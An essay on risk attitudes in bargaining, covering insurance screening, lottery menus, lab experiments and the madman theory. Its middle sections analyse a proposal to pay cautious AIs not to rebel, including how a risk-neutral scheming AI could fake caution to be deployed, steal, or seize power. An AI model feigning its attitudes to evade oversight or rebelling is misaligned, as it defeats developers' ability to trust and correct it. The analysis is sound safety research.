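*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies insurers that can't tell which customers are likely to have accidents. Asking customers is useless, since everyone would claim to be careful. But people who expect accidents value extra cover more, so an insurer can learn something from how much cover each customer buys.

To illustrate their model, suppose every customer has $100 and square-root utility, and an accident would cost the whole $100. Careless customers have an accident with probability one half, and careful customers with probability one fifth. Competition pushes prices down to the average cost of claims, so careless customers pay $50 for full cover. Insurers can't sell full cover to careful customers for $20, because careless customers would buy it too. But they can sell $24 of cover for $4.80, because careless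 customers very slightly prefer full cover at $50, while careful customers prefer the small policy.

This arrangement hurts the careful customers without helping the careless. Having to leave most of their loss uninsured is as bad for the careful as losing about $4.60. Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that if high-risk customers admitted they were high-risk, some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

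Competition can also make the menu unsustainable. If only one customer in ten is careless, a rival could sell everyone full cover for $24. Both types would switch, and the rival would make a profit because claims would average $23. But this single policy would not last either, because another insurer could attract the careful customers with slightly less cover at a lower price. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that such a market may have no equilibrium. In 1977, Stiglitz studied a monopoly insurer, which avoids this problem because no rival can undercut its menu. Ben is in a similar position if Ana has nobody else to bargain with.

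A seller can use risk to separate buyers, too. Suppose Ben is selling a painting to someone who is equally likely to value it at $100 or at $60, and who has square-root utility over the gain from buying it. His best single price is $60, which both types will pay. But he could offer a choice between buying it for $77 and a three-quarters chance of buying it for $60. A buyer who values the painting at $100 gets a utility of √23, or 4.80, from the first option and three quarters of √40, or 4.74, from the second, so she pays $77. A buyer who values it at $60 takes the second option, and Ben earns $61 on average.

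The scheme would not be worthwhile with risk-neutral buyers, because Ben could charge the eager one no more than $70 and would earn only $57.50 on average. Ben also needs some resolve, because when a reluctant buyer loses the draw, he has to refuse to sell her a painting he now knows she would buy for $60.

Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, worked out the general theory. Sellers have a reason to insure cautious buyers, who will pay to avoid risk, but also to expose low bidders to risk so that eager buyers bid high. Under their assumptions, the best auction fully insures the most eager buyers against losing, while sufficiently reluctant buyers may have to pay a penalty if they lose. Maskin and Riley note that Matthews had studied much the same problem for buyers with constant absolute risk aversion.

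Insurers want to learn how likely customers are to have accidents, and sellers want to learn how eager buyers are. Both use people's dislike of risk to find out, but the hidden trait is not itself a risk attitude in either setting. The interaction also ends with the customer's choice. An insurer that sells someone a small policy does not later use what it has learned to charge them more for something else.

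### Menus for measuring risk attitudes

To measure risk attitudes directly, economists offer people menus of gambles. In one of the best-known early versions, published in 1980, Hans Binswanger offered villagers in India a choice of eight coin tosses. With the largest real prizes, the safest option paid 50 rupees whatever happened, and the riskiest paid 200 or nothing. The options in between had higher averages than the safest but wider spreads. Someone with square-root utility and no other money would choose the one that paid 30 or 150 rupees. A risk-neutral person would choose either the riskiest option or the one that paid 10 or 190 rupees, which tied for the highest average.

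Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman later used a shorter list of five coin tosses: $16 either way, $12 or $24, $8 or $32, $4 or $40, and nothing or $48. Each step down the list raises the average prize by $2 and widens the gap between the prizes. A risk-neutral person chooses the last toss, and someone with square-root utility chooses the third.

In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a procedure in which people make ten choices, listed in rows, between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both gambles have a 10 percent chance of the higher prize. The chance rises by ten percentage points with each row, until both pay the higher prize for certain in the last. Almost everyone should start with the safer gamble and switch to the riskier one at some point. A risk-neutral person switches after four rows and someone with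 square-root utility after six. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays only for that one, so that people can answer each row as if it were their only choice.

All three procedures give a range rather than an exact figure. For instance, six safe choices in Holt and Laury's list fit any exponent between about 0.32 and 0.59. Experimenters disagree about how reliable such measurements are, but participants have little reason to lie, because the experimenter pays them their prize and does not bargain with them afterwards.

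### When the answer will be used against her

Now suppose Ben does intend to bargain with Ana afterwards, over how to divide $200. He will insist on the Nash solution, which gives her $66.67 if he believes she has square-root utility and $100 if he believes she is risk-neutral. He offers her the same menu before they bargain, and she knows how he will use her answer.

| Ana's choice | Worth to a cautious Ana (utility) | Worth to a risk-neutral Ana (average) |
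|---|---|---|
| $40 for sure, then a share of $66.67 | √106.67 = 10.33 | $106.67 |
| Even chance of $100 or nothing, then a share of $100 | ½√200 + ½√100 = 12.07 | $150.00 |

Both types now take the ticket, so Ben learns nothing from the choice. Ana's share rises by $33.33 when she looks bold, so the ticket in effect comes with that much extra money, which outweighs her dislike of the gamble.

Ben could raise the prizes about tenfold, so that the gamble matters more to Ana than the share. Given a choice between $400 for sure and an even chance of $1,000, the cautious Ana gets a utility of 21.60 from honesty and 21.58 from pretending, so she slightly prefers to tell the truth. But Ben would then give away at least $400 to save $33.33.

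These figures rest on two simplifications. One is that Ben calculates Ana's share from the $200 alone and ignores what she wins in the test. If he counted the $40 as part of her wealth, the Nash solution would give an honest, cautious Ana about $88. She would still do better by pretending, but she would stop if the prizes were only five or six times as large.

The other is that Ana has no money besides what is on the table. If she had $1,000 in the bank and square-root utility over her total wealth, she would honestly choose the ticket over the $40. Ben would be wrong to read this as risk neutrality, but the mistake would cost him little because her honest share would already be almost $99.

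### A bet on the share itself

A cheaper test puts the share at risk. Ana can either accept $66.67 or claim the risk-neutral share of $100 on condition that a fair coin toss then adds or subtracts $95, leaving her with $195 or $5.

A cautious Ana values this gamble at a sure $65.60, slightly less than $66.67, so she doesn't make the claim. A risk-neutral Ana values it at its average of $100, so she does make the claim. The test costs her nothing on average, and it costs Ben nothing on average if he is also risk-neutral. The stake has to be at least slightly over $94, because with a smaller one the cautious Ana would prefer to pretend to be risk-neutral.

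In the earlier menu, a pretender still got her $100 share in the worst case, when she won nothing. Here she may be left with $5, which someone with square-root utility strongly dislikes.

But Ana must actually pay if she loses. If she could refuse and keep her $100, the toss would offer an even chance of $195 or $100, and every type would take it. Ben must also be unable to back out if he owes her $195 of the $200. They could deposit the whole sum with a third party who pays it out after the toss. Two states in a crisis would struggle to find such a third party.

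Ben may be tempted to offer worse odds. A risk-neutral Ana would take an even chance of $140 or nothing over a sure $66.67, because the bet is worth $70 on average. A cautious Ana would take the sure amount. If Ben could impose this menu, he would learn her type and keep most of the advantage he has when she is cautious. But a risk-neutral Ana has good reason to propose the fair bet before he can offer this menu.

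The test also becomes more expensive when there are more types to tell apart. Suppose Ana's utility function might also be x^¾, which would entitle her to $85.71. To prove that she is no more cautious than this, she has to bet about $71 of her share. Taking the bet is worth the same to her as receiving about $77 for sure, so honesty costs her about $9. She would then rather claim to be risk-neutral, even if she had to stake the whole $100. Ben can stop her only by making that claim less attractive, for example by offering an even chance of $192 or nothing. A risk-neutral Ana then also loses $4 on average and, like the careful drivers, pays to distinguish herself from those who would imitate her.

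### Paying an AI not to rebel

Risk attitudes matter similarly in Forethought's plan to pay cautious AIs to cooperate, which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill set out in June 2026. The payments are for an AI that has acquired goals its developers did not intend. If the developers will shut it down or retrain it as soon as it pursues those goals, it has little to lose by rebelling. A wage would give it something to lose, and after some vetting it could spend the money as it liked.

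Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole universe's resources by rebelling. If it is risk-neutral, it will cooperate only for more than half of those resources, even if it is certain of getting paid. If it thinks the promise has a 51 percent chance of being kept, it will want about 98 percent of them. Forethought points out that such a payment would be absurdly expensive and might put the AI in a good position to seize the rest. The AI would also have little reason to believe the offer.

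An AI with the CARA utility function 1 − e^(−αw) needs far less. Its utility can never exceed 1, so a 50 percent chance of everything is worth at most 0.5. Let s be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and p the chance that the developers pay as promised. The AI prefers a payment of x dollars if p(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than s, which means that

x > (1/α) × ln[p/(p − s)].

With α = 0.01 and s = 0.5, this gives the following amounts, rounded up to the next dollar:

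| AI's confidence that it will get paid | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 75% | $110 |
| 99% | $71 |

Forethought calculates that $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. The difference between the two kinds of AI is just as large for small favours. Suppose doing a task honestly would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe to do it, while the cautious one would want $1.99.

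More caution is not always better. Forethought considers an AI that could also steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it. Its three options form a menu, and what it chooses depends on α:

| α | Utility of rebelling (50% chance of everything) | Utility of cooperating (51% chance of $394) | Utility of stealing (99% chance of $10) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.166 | 0.010 | Rebel |
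| 0.01 | 0.5000 | 0.5001 | 0.094 | Cooperate |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.626 | Steal |

With these numbers, an offer of $394 keeps an AI honest only if α is between about 0.01 and 0.07. A larger offer lowers the bottom of this range, so at $39,400 an AI with α = 0.0001 would cooperate too. But no offer raises the top of the range. An AI that steals $10 does so because it doubts that the developers will pay, and a larger promise does not remove that doubt.

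Developers would want to know an AI's risk attitude before making the offer, since whether it cooperates depends on that attitude. If they made the offer and waited, they would learn that an AI was risk-neutral only when it rebelled. But the AI may have reasons to mislead them about its attitude.

### Two reasons for an AI to pretend

A cautious AI might want to appear less cautious to get paid more. This inference from the payment formula assumes that developers pay each AI only as much as its measured risk attitude requires. An AI with α = 0.01 needs about $394, while one with α = 0.000001 needs about $3.94 million. The first AI could therefore increase its pay ten-thousandfold by choosing a few gambles it dislikes.

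Yet the larger offer may barely tempt the cautious AI. If it thinks the promise has a 51 percent chance of being kept, the offer of $394 is worth a sure $69 to it and the offer of $3.94 million is worth a sure $71, because either payment would bring its utility close to its limit. The temptation is much stronger if it trusts the developers completely. An honest AI would then get about $70 and a pretender about $693,000, and the cautious AI would accept nearly a 50 percent risk of ending up with nothing for a chance at the larger sum.

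Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum anyway, partly to leave a margin for error and partly because future AIs may have interests that matter morally. If developers paid every AI the same generous wage, whatever its measured attitude, a cautious AI would have no reason to exaggerate its boldness. Exaggerating too much would also risk more than the AI could gain, because developers who thought it was fully risk-neutral would be more likely to retrain it than to offer it half the universe.

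The opposite incentive is more dangerous. A risk-neutral AI might want to pass for a cautious one so that developers trust and deploy it. Forethought does discuss this case. It warns that an "ambitious" AI, one that places a high value on very large quantities of resources, would try to keep its ambitions through the training if it was already scheming. If it succeeded, it would rebel once deployed.

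Such an AI would lose very little by pretending. Each time it took $40 instead of an even chance of $100, it would give up $10 on average. After a million choices it would lose $10 million, a trivial amount next to a 50 percent chance of controlling everything. Ben could have fixed his menu by raising the prizes, but no developer could offer prizes large enough to outweigh a chance of taking over the world.

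A fair bet would not help an AI prove that it is cautious either. Ana could prove that she was bold by accepting one, because a cautious person would have hated it. But a risk-neutral AI can turn down any number of fair bets without losing anything on average. To prove its caution, an AI has to give up money on average in exchange for safety, and an impostor can do the same if being trusted is worth more to it than the money.

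Forethought's main answer is to make AIs cautious before they are able to scheme. An AI has no reason to fake a risk attitude until it understands its situation and has long-term goals, and Forethought expects it to learn caution faster than it would learn to follow instructions reliably. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to make risk-averse choices with only 32 examples. Forethought also argues that caution is a broad target, because an AI could have the wrong goals and still pursue them without wanting to gamble for enormous resources.

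If this works, payments could also reveal an AI's goals. Developers could give it a modest sum to spend freely and see what it buys. A cautious AI that secretly wanted paperclips would buy them, since it would value the sure gain more than staying hidden and hoping for a successful rebellion. A risk-neutral AI with the same secret goal would have reason to stay hidden by spending the money as a well-behaved AI would. Innocent spending would therefore not distinguish an AI with good goals from a risk-neutral AI with bad ones, which is the most dangerous kind.

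### Training with real lotteries

Resource Lottery Training, one of Forethought's proposed training methods, uses a menu like Binswanger's to train an AI. Developers offer the AI a choice between lotteries and work out which option has the higher expected utility under the utility function they want it to have. They use standard training techniques to make the AI more likely to choose that option. Then they run the lottery it chose and let it decide what to do with any winnings.

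The right choice depends on the size of the prizes. Forethought's example is a choice between $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10. An AI with α = 0.01 should take the gamble, which is worth about $4.88 to it. If all the amounts are ten times larger, it should take the sure $40, because the gamble is then worth only about $38. An AI that learned to always pick the sure amount would be too cautious. Developers would therefore vary the prizes and the odds, along with the kind of resource, the number of options and the AI's starting wealth. Sometimes they would have the AI estimate the odds.

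CARA makes these lessons easier to grade. To grade Ana's choice between $40 and the ticket, someone would need to know how much money she had in the bank. A CARA agent's choices don't depend on its wealth, so developers don't have to know how much money the AI thinks it has, or whether it counts money that belongs to its other copies.

The lotteries have to pay out real resources. Future AIs will probably be able to recognise fake offers, which would make them less likely to believe the developer's real ones. An AI that treated the lotteries as make-believe could also learn to choose cautiously in them without changing its attitude to risk where it cared about the outcome. The developer can afford real prizes because the sums are small, and each payment adds to its record of honouring its offers.

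Paying the AI in points that it can't spend would be even cheaper, but Forethought worries that it might come to care about points cautiously while remaining risk-neutral about paperclips. Money is different because it can buy paperclips. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, is risk-neutral about them, knows that each extra dollar buys the same number of them, and always chooses whatever serves its goal best. It must then be risk-neutral about money too, so training that made it cautious about money would have to change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought conjectures that the goal would change, since mistaken beliefs or irrational choices would hurt its performance in the rest of its training. For the same reason, Forethought distinguishes its proposal from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which makes AIs cautious about their training score rather than about resources.

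The conjecture doesn't account for a scheming AI. Such an AI can be rational, with a risk-neutral goal and accurate beliefs, and still choose the cautious lottery every time, because looking cautious is the best way to get more paperclips later. Real prizes stop it from dismissing the choice as a game, but it can still treat the choice as a test.

Forethought acknowledges two other weaknesses of the method. Lotteries can take up only a small part of an AI's training, and the rest might teach it a different attitude to risk. An AI might also learn to be cautious when it knows the odds, but not when it has to judge for itself whether a rebellion would succeed.

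Its alternative is to pay the AI throughout its ordinary training, according to its scores. In the simplest version, with a single task scored between 0 and 1, the payment is the sum whose utility equals the score. With α = 0.01, a score of 0.5 earns $69, a score of 0.9 earns $230 and a score of 0.99 earns $461. As the AI gets better at raising its average score, it also gets better at raising the average utility of its pay, even if nobody knows what odds it had in mind. The AI would learn nothing about risk from tasks it can only pass or fail, because there are just two possible payments and every type prefers the larger one. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in those tasks.

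Developers would still train AIs on small prizes. Forethought suggests training on gambles below $1,000 and testing on gambles of up to $100,000, but it accepts that nobody can safely train or test an AI on a real opportunity to take over the world.

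## Controlled experiments with people

The theory of feigned, delegated and adopted recklessness depends largely on the prediction that the more risk-averse bargainer gets the worse deal. Researchers can test this prediction in a laboratory by measuring people's risk attitudes before they bargain. They can also choose the prizes so that risk attitudes make no difference.

### Does caution cost anything?

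Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, describes experiments of both kinds. In the first kind, two players divided lottery tickets, and each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a prize. If they failed to agree, neither won anything. Because each player could end up with only the prize or nothing, even a very cautious player wanted as many tickets as possible. Nash's theory therefore predicts an even split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

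Players who knew only their own prize tended to split the tickets evenly. But when one player could win $20 and the other $5, and the $5 player knew this, agreements clustered around two divisions. These were the even split and an 80-20 split in favor of the $5 player, which gave each player an expected $4 on average. Roth calls such natural-looking divisions focal points, and Nash's theory does not account for them.

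These games also show what can happen when bargainers doubt each other's word. Talks failed most often, 33 percent of the time, when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player knew only their own, but the $5 player didn't know that. The $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, but the $5 player couldn't tell honest doubt from a bargaining ploy. When players were not told what the other side knew, $5 players who knew both prizes demanded more and got better terms but reached fewer agreements, so on average they earned no more than $5 players who knew only their own prize. Sane bluffers in the bluffing game also gained nothing on average, although the $5 players, unlike the bluffers, were making a true claim.

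Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985) ran three experiments to test the effect of caution itself in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*. They first measured players' risk attitudes with choices such as $5 for sure or a gamble between $16 and $4. They then paired more cautious players with less cautious ones to divide lottery tickets again, but with three possible prizes for each player. Players won either a large or a small prize if they agreed, and received a third amount if they did not.

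Each pair played one game in which failing to agree paid more than the small prize and one in which it paid less. In the first game, a player who agreed and then lost the lottery ended up worse off than if the talks had failed. Theory predicts that the cautious player will get better terms in the first game than in the second, because she needs more tickets to make an agreement worth the risk.

The results supported this prediction only modestly. In the range of prizes the researchers used, caution mattered less than some focal points had in the earlier experiments.

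A small effect is roughly what the theory implies for such sums. Suppose both players can win $16 or $4, one is risk-neutral, and the other has square-root utility and no other money. The Nash solution gives the cautious player about 52 percent of the tickets if failure to agree pays each player $5, and about 47 percent if it pays $3. The difference is worth about 50 cents to her on average. The $20 player lost 30 percent of the tickets, worth $6 on average, in moving from one focal point to the other.

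### When one side bears the risk

*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) studied deals in which only one side bears the risk. One player received a fixed payment, like an employee on a salary. The other, the residual claimant, kept the rest of a sum whose size became known only after they agreed. In theory, this risk can strengthen the claimant's bargaining position, because someone whose income is uncertain may value an extra euro more and so may hold out longer for it.

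The main experiment had 48 students at Maastricht University, who kept the same role for ten rounds. In each round, a pair had four minutes to agree on the fixed payment and could communicate only by sending and accepting offers. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The sum to divide always averaged €20, and all its possible sizes were equally likely. One round, picked at random, counted for payment.

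| Possible sums | Average fixed payment when they agreed | Talks that failed | Claimant's average earnings, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4% | €9.40 |
| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6% | €9.70 |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 15% | €8.90 |
| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10% | €9.80 |
| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 19% | €9.10 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and rounded to the nearest ten cents. Claimants got better terms as their risk grew. With the riskiest sum, they agreed to pay €1.36 less than when the sum was certain. But talks failed more often, in nine of 48 negotiations instead of two. Including failed talks, claimants earned slightly less on average from the riskiest sum than from the certain one, while the fixed-payment players' average fell from €9.71 to €7.14.

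Many of the failures may have come from a disagreement about fairness. Fixed-payment players generally thought €10 was fair whatever the risk, while claimants thought bearing the most risk entitled them to pay about €8. Talks also failed less often when €20 was one of the possible sums, which meant an even deal could leave both players with the same amount. They failed in eight of 96 such negotiations, compared with 16 of 96 when the sum was uncertain and could not be €20.

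Across all the sums, more risk-averse players got worse terms in either role. The experimenters estimated that a fixed-payment player with square-root utility got about €1 less than a risk-neutral one. The formula a/(a + b) predicts a difference of €3.33 when the sum is certain to be €20 and the other side is risk-neutral. But when the sum was certain, nearly everyone who reached an agreement split it equally, whatever their risk attitude. The formula therefore did worst when the sum was certain, which is the case used to calculate Ana's gain from lying.

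Bearing risk benefited the less risk-averse claimants, although Embrey and his colleagues had expected it to benefit those who were more risk-averse than their opponents. For claimants whose utility curve was no more concave than a square root, the certainty equivalent of an average agreement rose by €0.63, from about €10.08. It did not change significantly for more risk-averse claimants.

This gain excludes the talks that failed. If the bolder claimants failed as often as everyone else, 4 percent of the time without risk and 12.5 percent with it, then their average with failed talks included was about €9.66 without risk and €9.37 with it. So they probably didn't earn more overall under risk, even though the deals they reached were better.

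One possible explanation is that the fixed-payment players could not see how much the risk bothered their opponents, so they offered the compensation an average claimant would need, which was more than the bold ones needed. A bold claimant would then gain from being mistaken for a more cautious one, somewhat as in Osborne's waiting contest. In the published version of the study, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2021) instead emphasise that fixed-payment players bargained weakly when the sum was risky. According to the earlier paper, these players demanded less, conceded more and accepted more readily than claimants did, especially if they were risk-averse.

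A second experiment let 96 other claimants choose between two sums before bargaining. They chose the safer sum two thirds of the time, although less risk-averse claimants took the riskier one more often. About half the claimants gave up a certain €20 when the risky alternative could also turn out to be €20. For some pairs, the experimenters carried out the claimant's choice only 70 percent of the time, so that the other player couldn't be sure who was to blame for the risk. This made little difference, although the experimenters had expected it to make claimants bolder.

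All these estimates are fairly rough. The main experiment had just four independent groups, because the students met new partners only within their own group of 12.

### Optimists look like gamblers

A bargainer who refuses a reasonable offer may be overestimating what she will get if the talks fail. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, describes someone who faces an even chance of $100 or $200 without a deal. With square-root utility, she would settle for about $146. If she believed her chance of getting $200 was 54 percent, she would hold out for $150, as a risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs would.

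Dickinson measured both traits in 63 pairs of bargainers. He used Holt and Laury's list of lotteries with the prizes doubled, and then had each pair divide $2 in each of 15 two-minute rounds. In five rounds, pairs who failed to agree got nothing. In the other ten, if a pair failed to agree, a computer divided the money at random, with an average of $1 for each player. The computer's decisions varied little in five of those ten rounds and widely in the other five. Before each of the ten rounds, the players predicted the average decision.

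Talks failed 18 percent of the time when failure left both players with nothing, and about 60 percent of the time when a computer would then decide how to split the money. Many players were too optimistic about how much the computer would give them. When its decisions varied widely, sellers predicted they would get about $1.19 on average and buyers about $1.17, which together exceed the $2 available. Pairs with more optimistic predictions reached agreement less often.

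Dickinson detected no effect of measured risk aversion on how often talks failed. More risk-averse sellers settled for less, and their final positions were about 20 points (10 cents) lower on the scale the players bargained over. He found no similar effect for buyers. His models left most of the variation in the results unexplained. Each player also faced the same partner throughout, so a bad start could affect later rounds.

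Ben may persuade an optimist by showing her what usually happens when talks fail, but that won't work on a gambler, who already knows the odds and likes them. A menu of lotteries with stated odds, like the ones Ben considered offering Ana, can distinguish the two because it leaves little room for optimism about the odds.

### How stable is a measured risk attitude?

A menu of lotteries is useful only if people's choices from it carry over to other decisions. Even a small change in the task can alter the result. Kachelmeier and Shehata reported in 1992 that people seemed risk-seeking when they named a selling price for a gamble and risk-averse when they named a buying price. Participants also became more cautious as the prizes grew.

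Pedroni and colleagues compared six ways of measuring risk attitudes on 1,507 people in 2017. The methods often gave different results for how risk-averse a person was, and even for which of two people was more risk-averse. Frey and colleagues used many of the same measures and retested 109 people after about six months. Answers to questionnaires about risk-taking were fairly stable, but choices in experimental tasks were much less so. Andersen and colleagues used lists of paired lotteries like Holt and Laury's to retest people in Denmark over a period of up to 17 months. Individuals' results changed, but there was no general shift towards more or less caution.

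The weak effects of caution in these experiments may be partly due to unreliable measures of risk attitudes, which make the effects look smaller than they are. If half the variation in measured risk attitudes is noise, a simple statistical estimate of their effect on bargaining will be about half its true size. The €1 loss in the Maastricht experiment might then really be €2, still less than the formula's €3.33.

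Small prizes raise a different difficulty. Suppose a student has €1,000 in the bank and square-root utility over her total wealth. If she bargains over €20 with a risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution gives her about one cent less than half. If her measured risk aversion costs her a whole euro, she must be treating the experiment's money as separate from her savings. An experiment with small prizes can show whether people who dislike gambles concede sooner, but not how much caution costs someone negotiating over a house.

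### Bargaining through someone else

In theory, sending a delegate can win a better share but can also make talks fail, especially when both sides do it. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found that bargaining was substantially less efficient when agents took the place of their principals. They proposed this as an explanation for why bargaining often seems to break down in the real world, where agents usually negotiate, even though face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory.

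This fits the theory of two tough delegates better than Kirstein's model of a single one, in which talks never fail. But delegation can reduce efficiency and still benefit the person who chose it. If a delegate raises Ana's share from half to 60 percent of the money, she gains on average as long as he causes fewer than one in six negotiations to fail.

Other experimenters have used the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder refuses the single offer. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, used it to study how a delegate affects how players see the game and how they play it. A delegate's presence can change a responder's choice even if the delegate's terms are no tougher than his principal's. For instance, a responder who would gladly punish a greedy proposer may hesitate if refusing also costs an innocent delegate his fee.

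In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had proposers hire agents who competed for the work. Offers were significantly higher when proposers had to use an agent than when they made the offers themselves. Ana, by contrast, would send Carl to give Ben less.

Several earlier experiments had pointed the other way. In one from 2010, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber let people hire agents to share money with a recipient who had no right to refuse. Recipients got less than when people decided for themselves, partly because people could pick agents who shared little. Choy and colleagues conclude that the result of delegating depends on how much power responders have to refuse and on how the agents' contracts work. This is plausible because an agent who loses his fee or his next client when an offer is refused has good reason to make generous offers.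 Like the estate agent on a small commission, he will take risks only if he gets some reward even when he fails.

A delegate may also be bolder than his principal even if he wasn't chosen for boldness. *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?* (Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments in which people tended to be less risk-averse when deciding for an anonymous stranger than when deciding for themselves. They were also less risk-averse than they believed the stranger to be, so the difference wasn't just a failed attempt to follow the stranger's wishes. Polman and Wu (2020) pooled many studies of this kind and found a difference in the same direction, though it was small on average.

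This can help or hurt Ana. Suppose Carl is as cautious with his own money as Ana is with hers, but uses x^¾ instead of x^½ as the utility function for her money. In the dispute over $60 and $40, he would accept a breakdown risk of up to about 26 percent, compared with about 18 percent for Ana. Ben has more reason to yield if he knows this, but if he doesn't, Carl will sometimes gamble with Ana's money when she would rather have taken the $40. However, Chakravarty and colleagues studied people choosing on behalf of someone else, and a delegate in a real negotiation also has to think about his fee and being blamed.

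### Acting angry

Someone who wants to look dangerous in a negotiation may lose her temper or behave so erratically that nobody knows what she will do next, but she rarely states her preferences outright.

Sinaceur and colleagues tested erratic behaviour in three experiments in *The advantages of being unpredictable* (2013). In one, pairs negotiated face to face, and one member of each pair either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. In another, people received angry or happy messages from a simulated opponent. In the third, they read about a negotiator who switched between anger and disappointment. In all three, people conceded more to an opponent whose emotions kept changing than to one who was consistently angry. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less in control when an opponent seemed unpredictable.

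People seem to understand that anger can be useful. In *Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions* (2009), Andrade and Ho used an ultimatum game in which responders reported how angry they were. Responders exaggerated their anger when they knew the proposer would see the report before making an offer.

Whether exaggeration works depends on whether the other side believes it. Côté, Hideg and van Kleef compared real and faked anger in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013). When negotiators showed anger they didn't feel, people trusted them less and demanded more from them than from negotiators who showed no emotion. But when negotiators worked up real anger before showing it, people thought they were tough and demanded less.

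In Ana's terms, becoming angry for a while succeeded, but feigning anger failed. Her temporary anger is a mild form of self-modification and carries some of the same risk, since she might refuse an offer she would accept once calm. The experiment also suggests that people can sometimes detect a faked emotion, although they can become suspicious without being certain.

Faked anger can also do harm after the deal. Campagna and colleagues found in 2016 that it brought little advantage during negotiations and left both sides angrier and less trusting afterwards, which damaged their later dealings. An experiment that ends when the two sides agree would miss this harm. It matters to business partners and neighbouring states, who have to deal with each other again, but not to a buyer who will never meet the seller again.

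All of these experiments concern emotions rather than risk attitudes. Someone may concede to an angry person for fear that the talks will fail, but also because anger suggests that the last offer was insulting, or to end an unpleasant conversation. A calm risk-lover would not prompt concessions for the last two reasons. So even a clear benefit from anger would be weak evidence that people gain by appearing to enjoy risk.

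### Seeming mad to a foreign enemy

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, used five survey experiments to test the madman strategy, an idea he traces to Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling. He randomly gave respondents different versions of an imagined situation and compared their answers. Random assignment let him separate the effect of a leader's apparent madness from the other ways real leaders differ.

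Schwartz found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. It also significantly harmed the leader at home, which might make the strategy less effective. He considers the bargaining result clearer support for the madman strategy than most earlier research found, though it falls well short of showing that a leader gains overall.

A leader may suffer at home for making a threat even when it succeeds, unlike the penalty for a bluff, which applies only when it fails. Suppose that every threat in the bluffing game lowers a sane person's payoff by an extra 0.2. If three in ten people are reckless, Ben still always concedes, but the gain from a bluff falls from 1 to 0.8. If only one in ten is reckless, Ben has to concede 60 percent of the time instead of 50 before sane people are willing to bluff, and they still gain nothing on average.

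Surveys are better at measuring how a leader's own voters react to his apparent madness than how foreign governments do. Voters can express their dislike in a survey much as they would in an election, though one question about an imaginary leader can't capture the effects of months of news coverage or party loyalty. In a real crisis, a small group of foreign officials decides whether to give in, drawing on intelligence reports, advisers and their memory of the leader's earlier threats. They may start a war if they wrongly conclude that he is bluffing, a risk that survey respondents don't face.

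## The historical record of leaders thought mad

Officials who face a seemingly mad leader in a real crisis have far more at stake than people answering a survey. Some have also left diaries, memos and intelligence reports, which historians can use to judge whether the officials believed the leader was mad and whether that belief changed what they did.

### Where the idea came from

Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can sometimes be wise to simulate madness. The idea became more pressing with nuclear weapons, because a threat of war is hard to believe if carrying it out might destroy the country that made it. In March 1959 the strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture in Boston called "The Political Uses of Madness". According to McManus's *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who backs a demand by threatening a war that would be ruinous for both sides. The threat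 works if he is "convincingly mad", which he can be in two ways. He may be so unpredictable that his victim sees at least a 1 percent chance of his doing anything at all, and even that small a chance of a ruinous war is reason enough to give in. Or he may be perfectly predictable but have strange goals, for example if he doesn't care how much harm a war does.

Schelling made a similar argument, citing fanatics and mental patients who get their way because others believe they would harm themselves. Ellsberg later said he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave and had never thought the strategy advisable for an American leader.

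The name "Madman Theory" comes from the 1978 memoir of H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, who attributed it to Nixon. According to Haldeman, Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that "I might do anything to stop the war". A memoir is weak evidence for the exact words, but a 1972 record published by Burr and Kimball (2015) supports the substance. In it, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a Pentagon official that the strategy was to convince opponents that the Americans might be "crazy" and might escalate far beyond what they had done so far.

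Ellsberg doubts that his lecture influenced Nixon. Burr and Kimball trace Nixon's belief in such threats to the Korean War, which ended while Nixon was Eisenhower's vice president. Eisenhower believed he had helped end it by warning China, through the Indian prime minister, that he would use nuclear weapons. When State Department officials looked for evidence of this warning in 1965, they found only vaguer signals that someone might have read as a nuclear threat. Burr and Kimball think China's leaders probably had more important reasons to settle, so the success on which Nixon based his strategy may never have happened.

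### Nixon's nuclear alert of 1969

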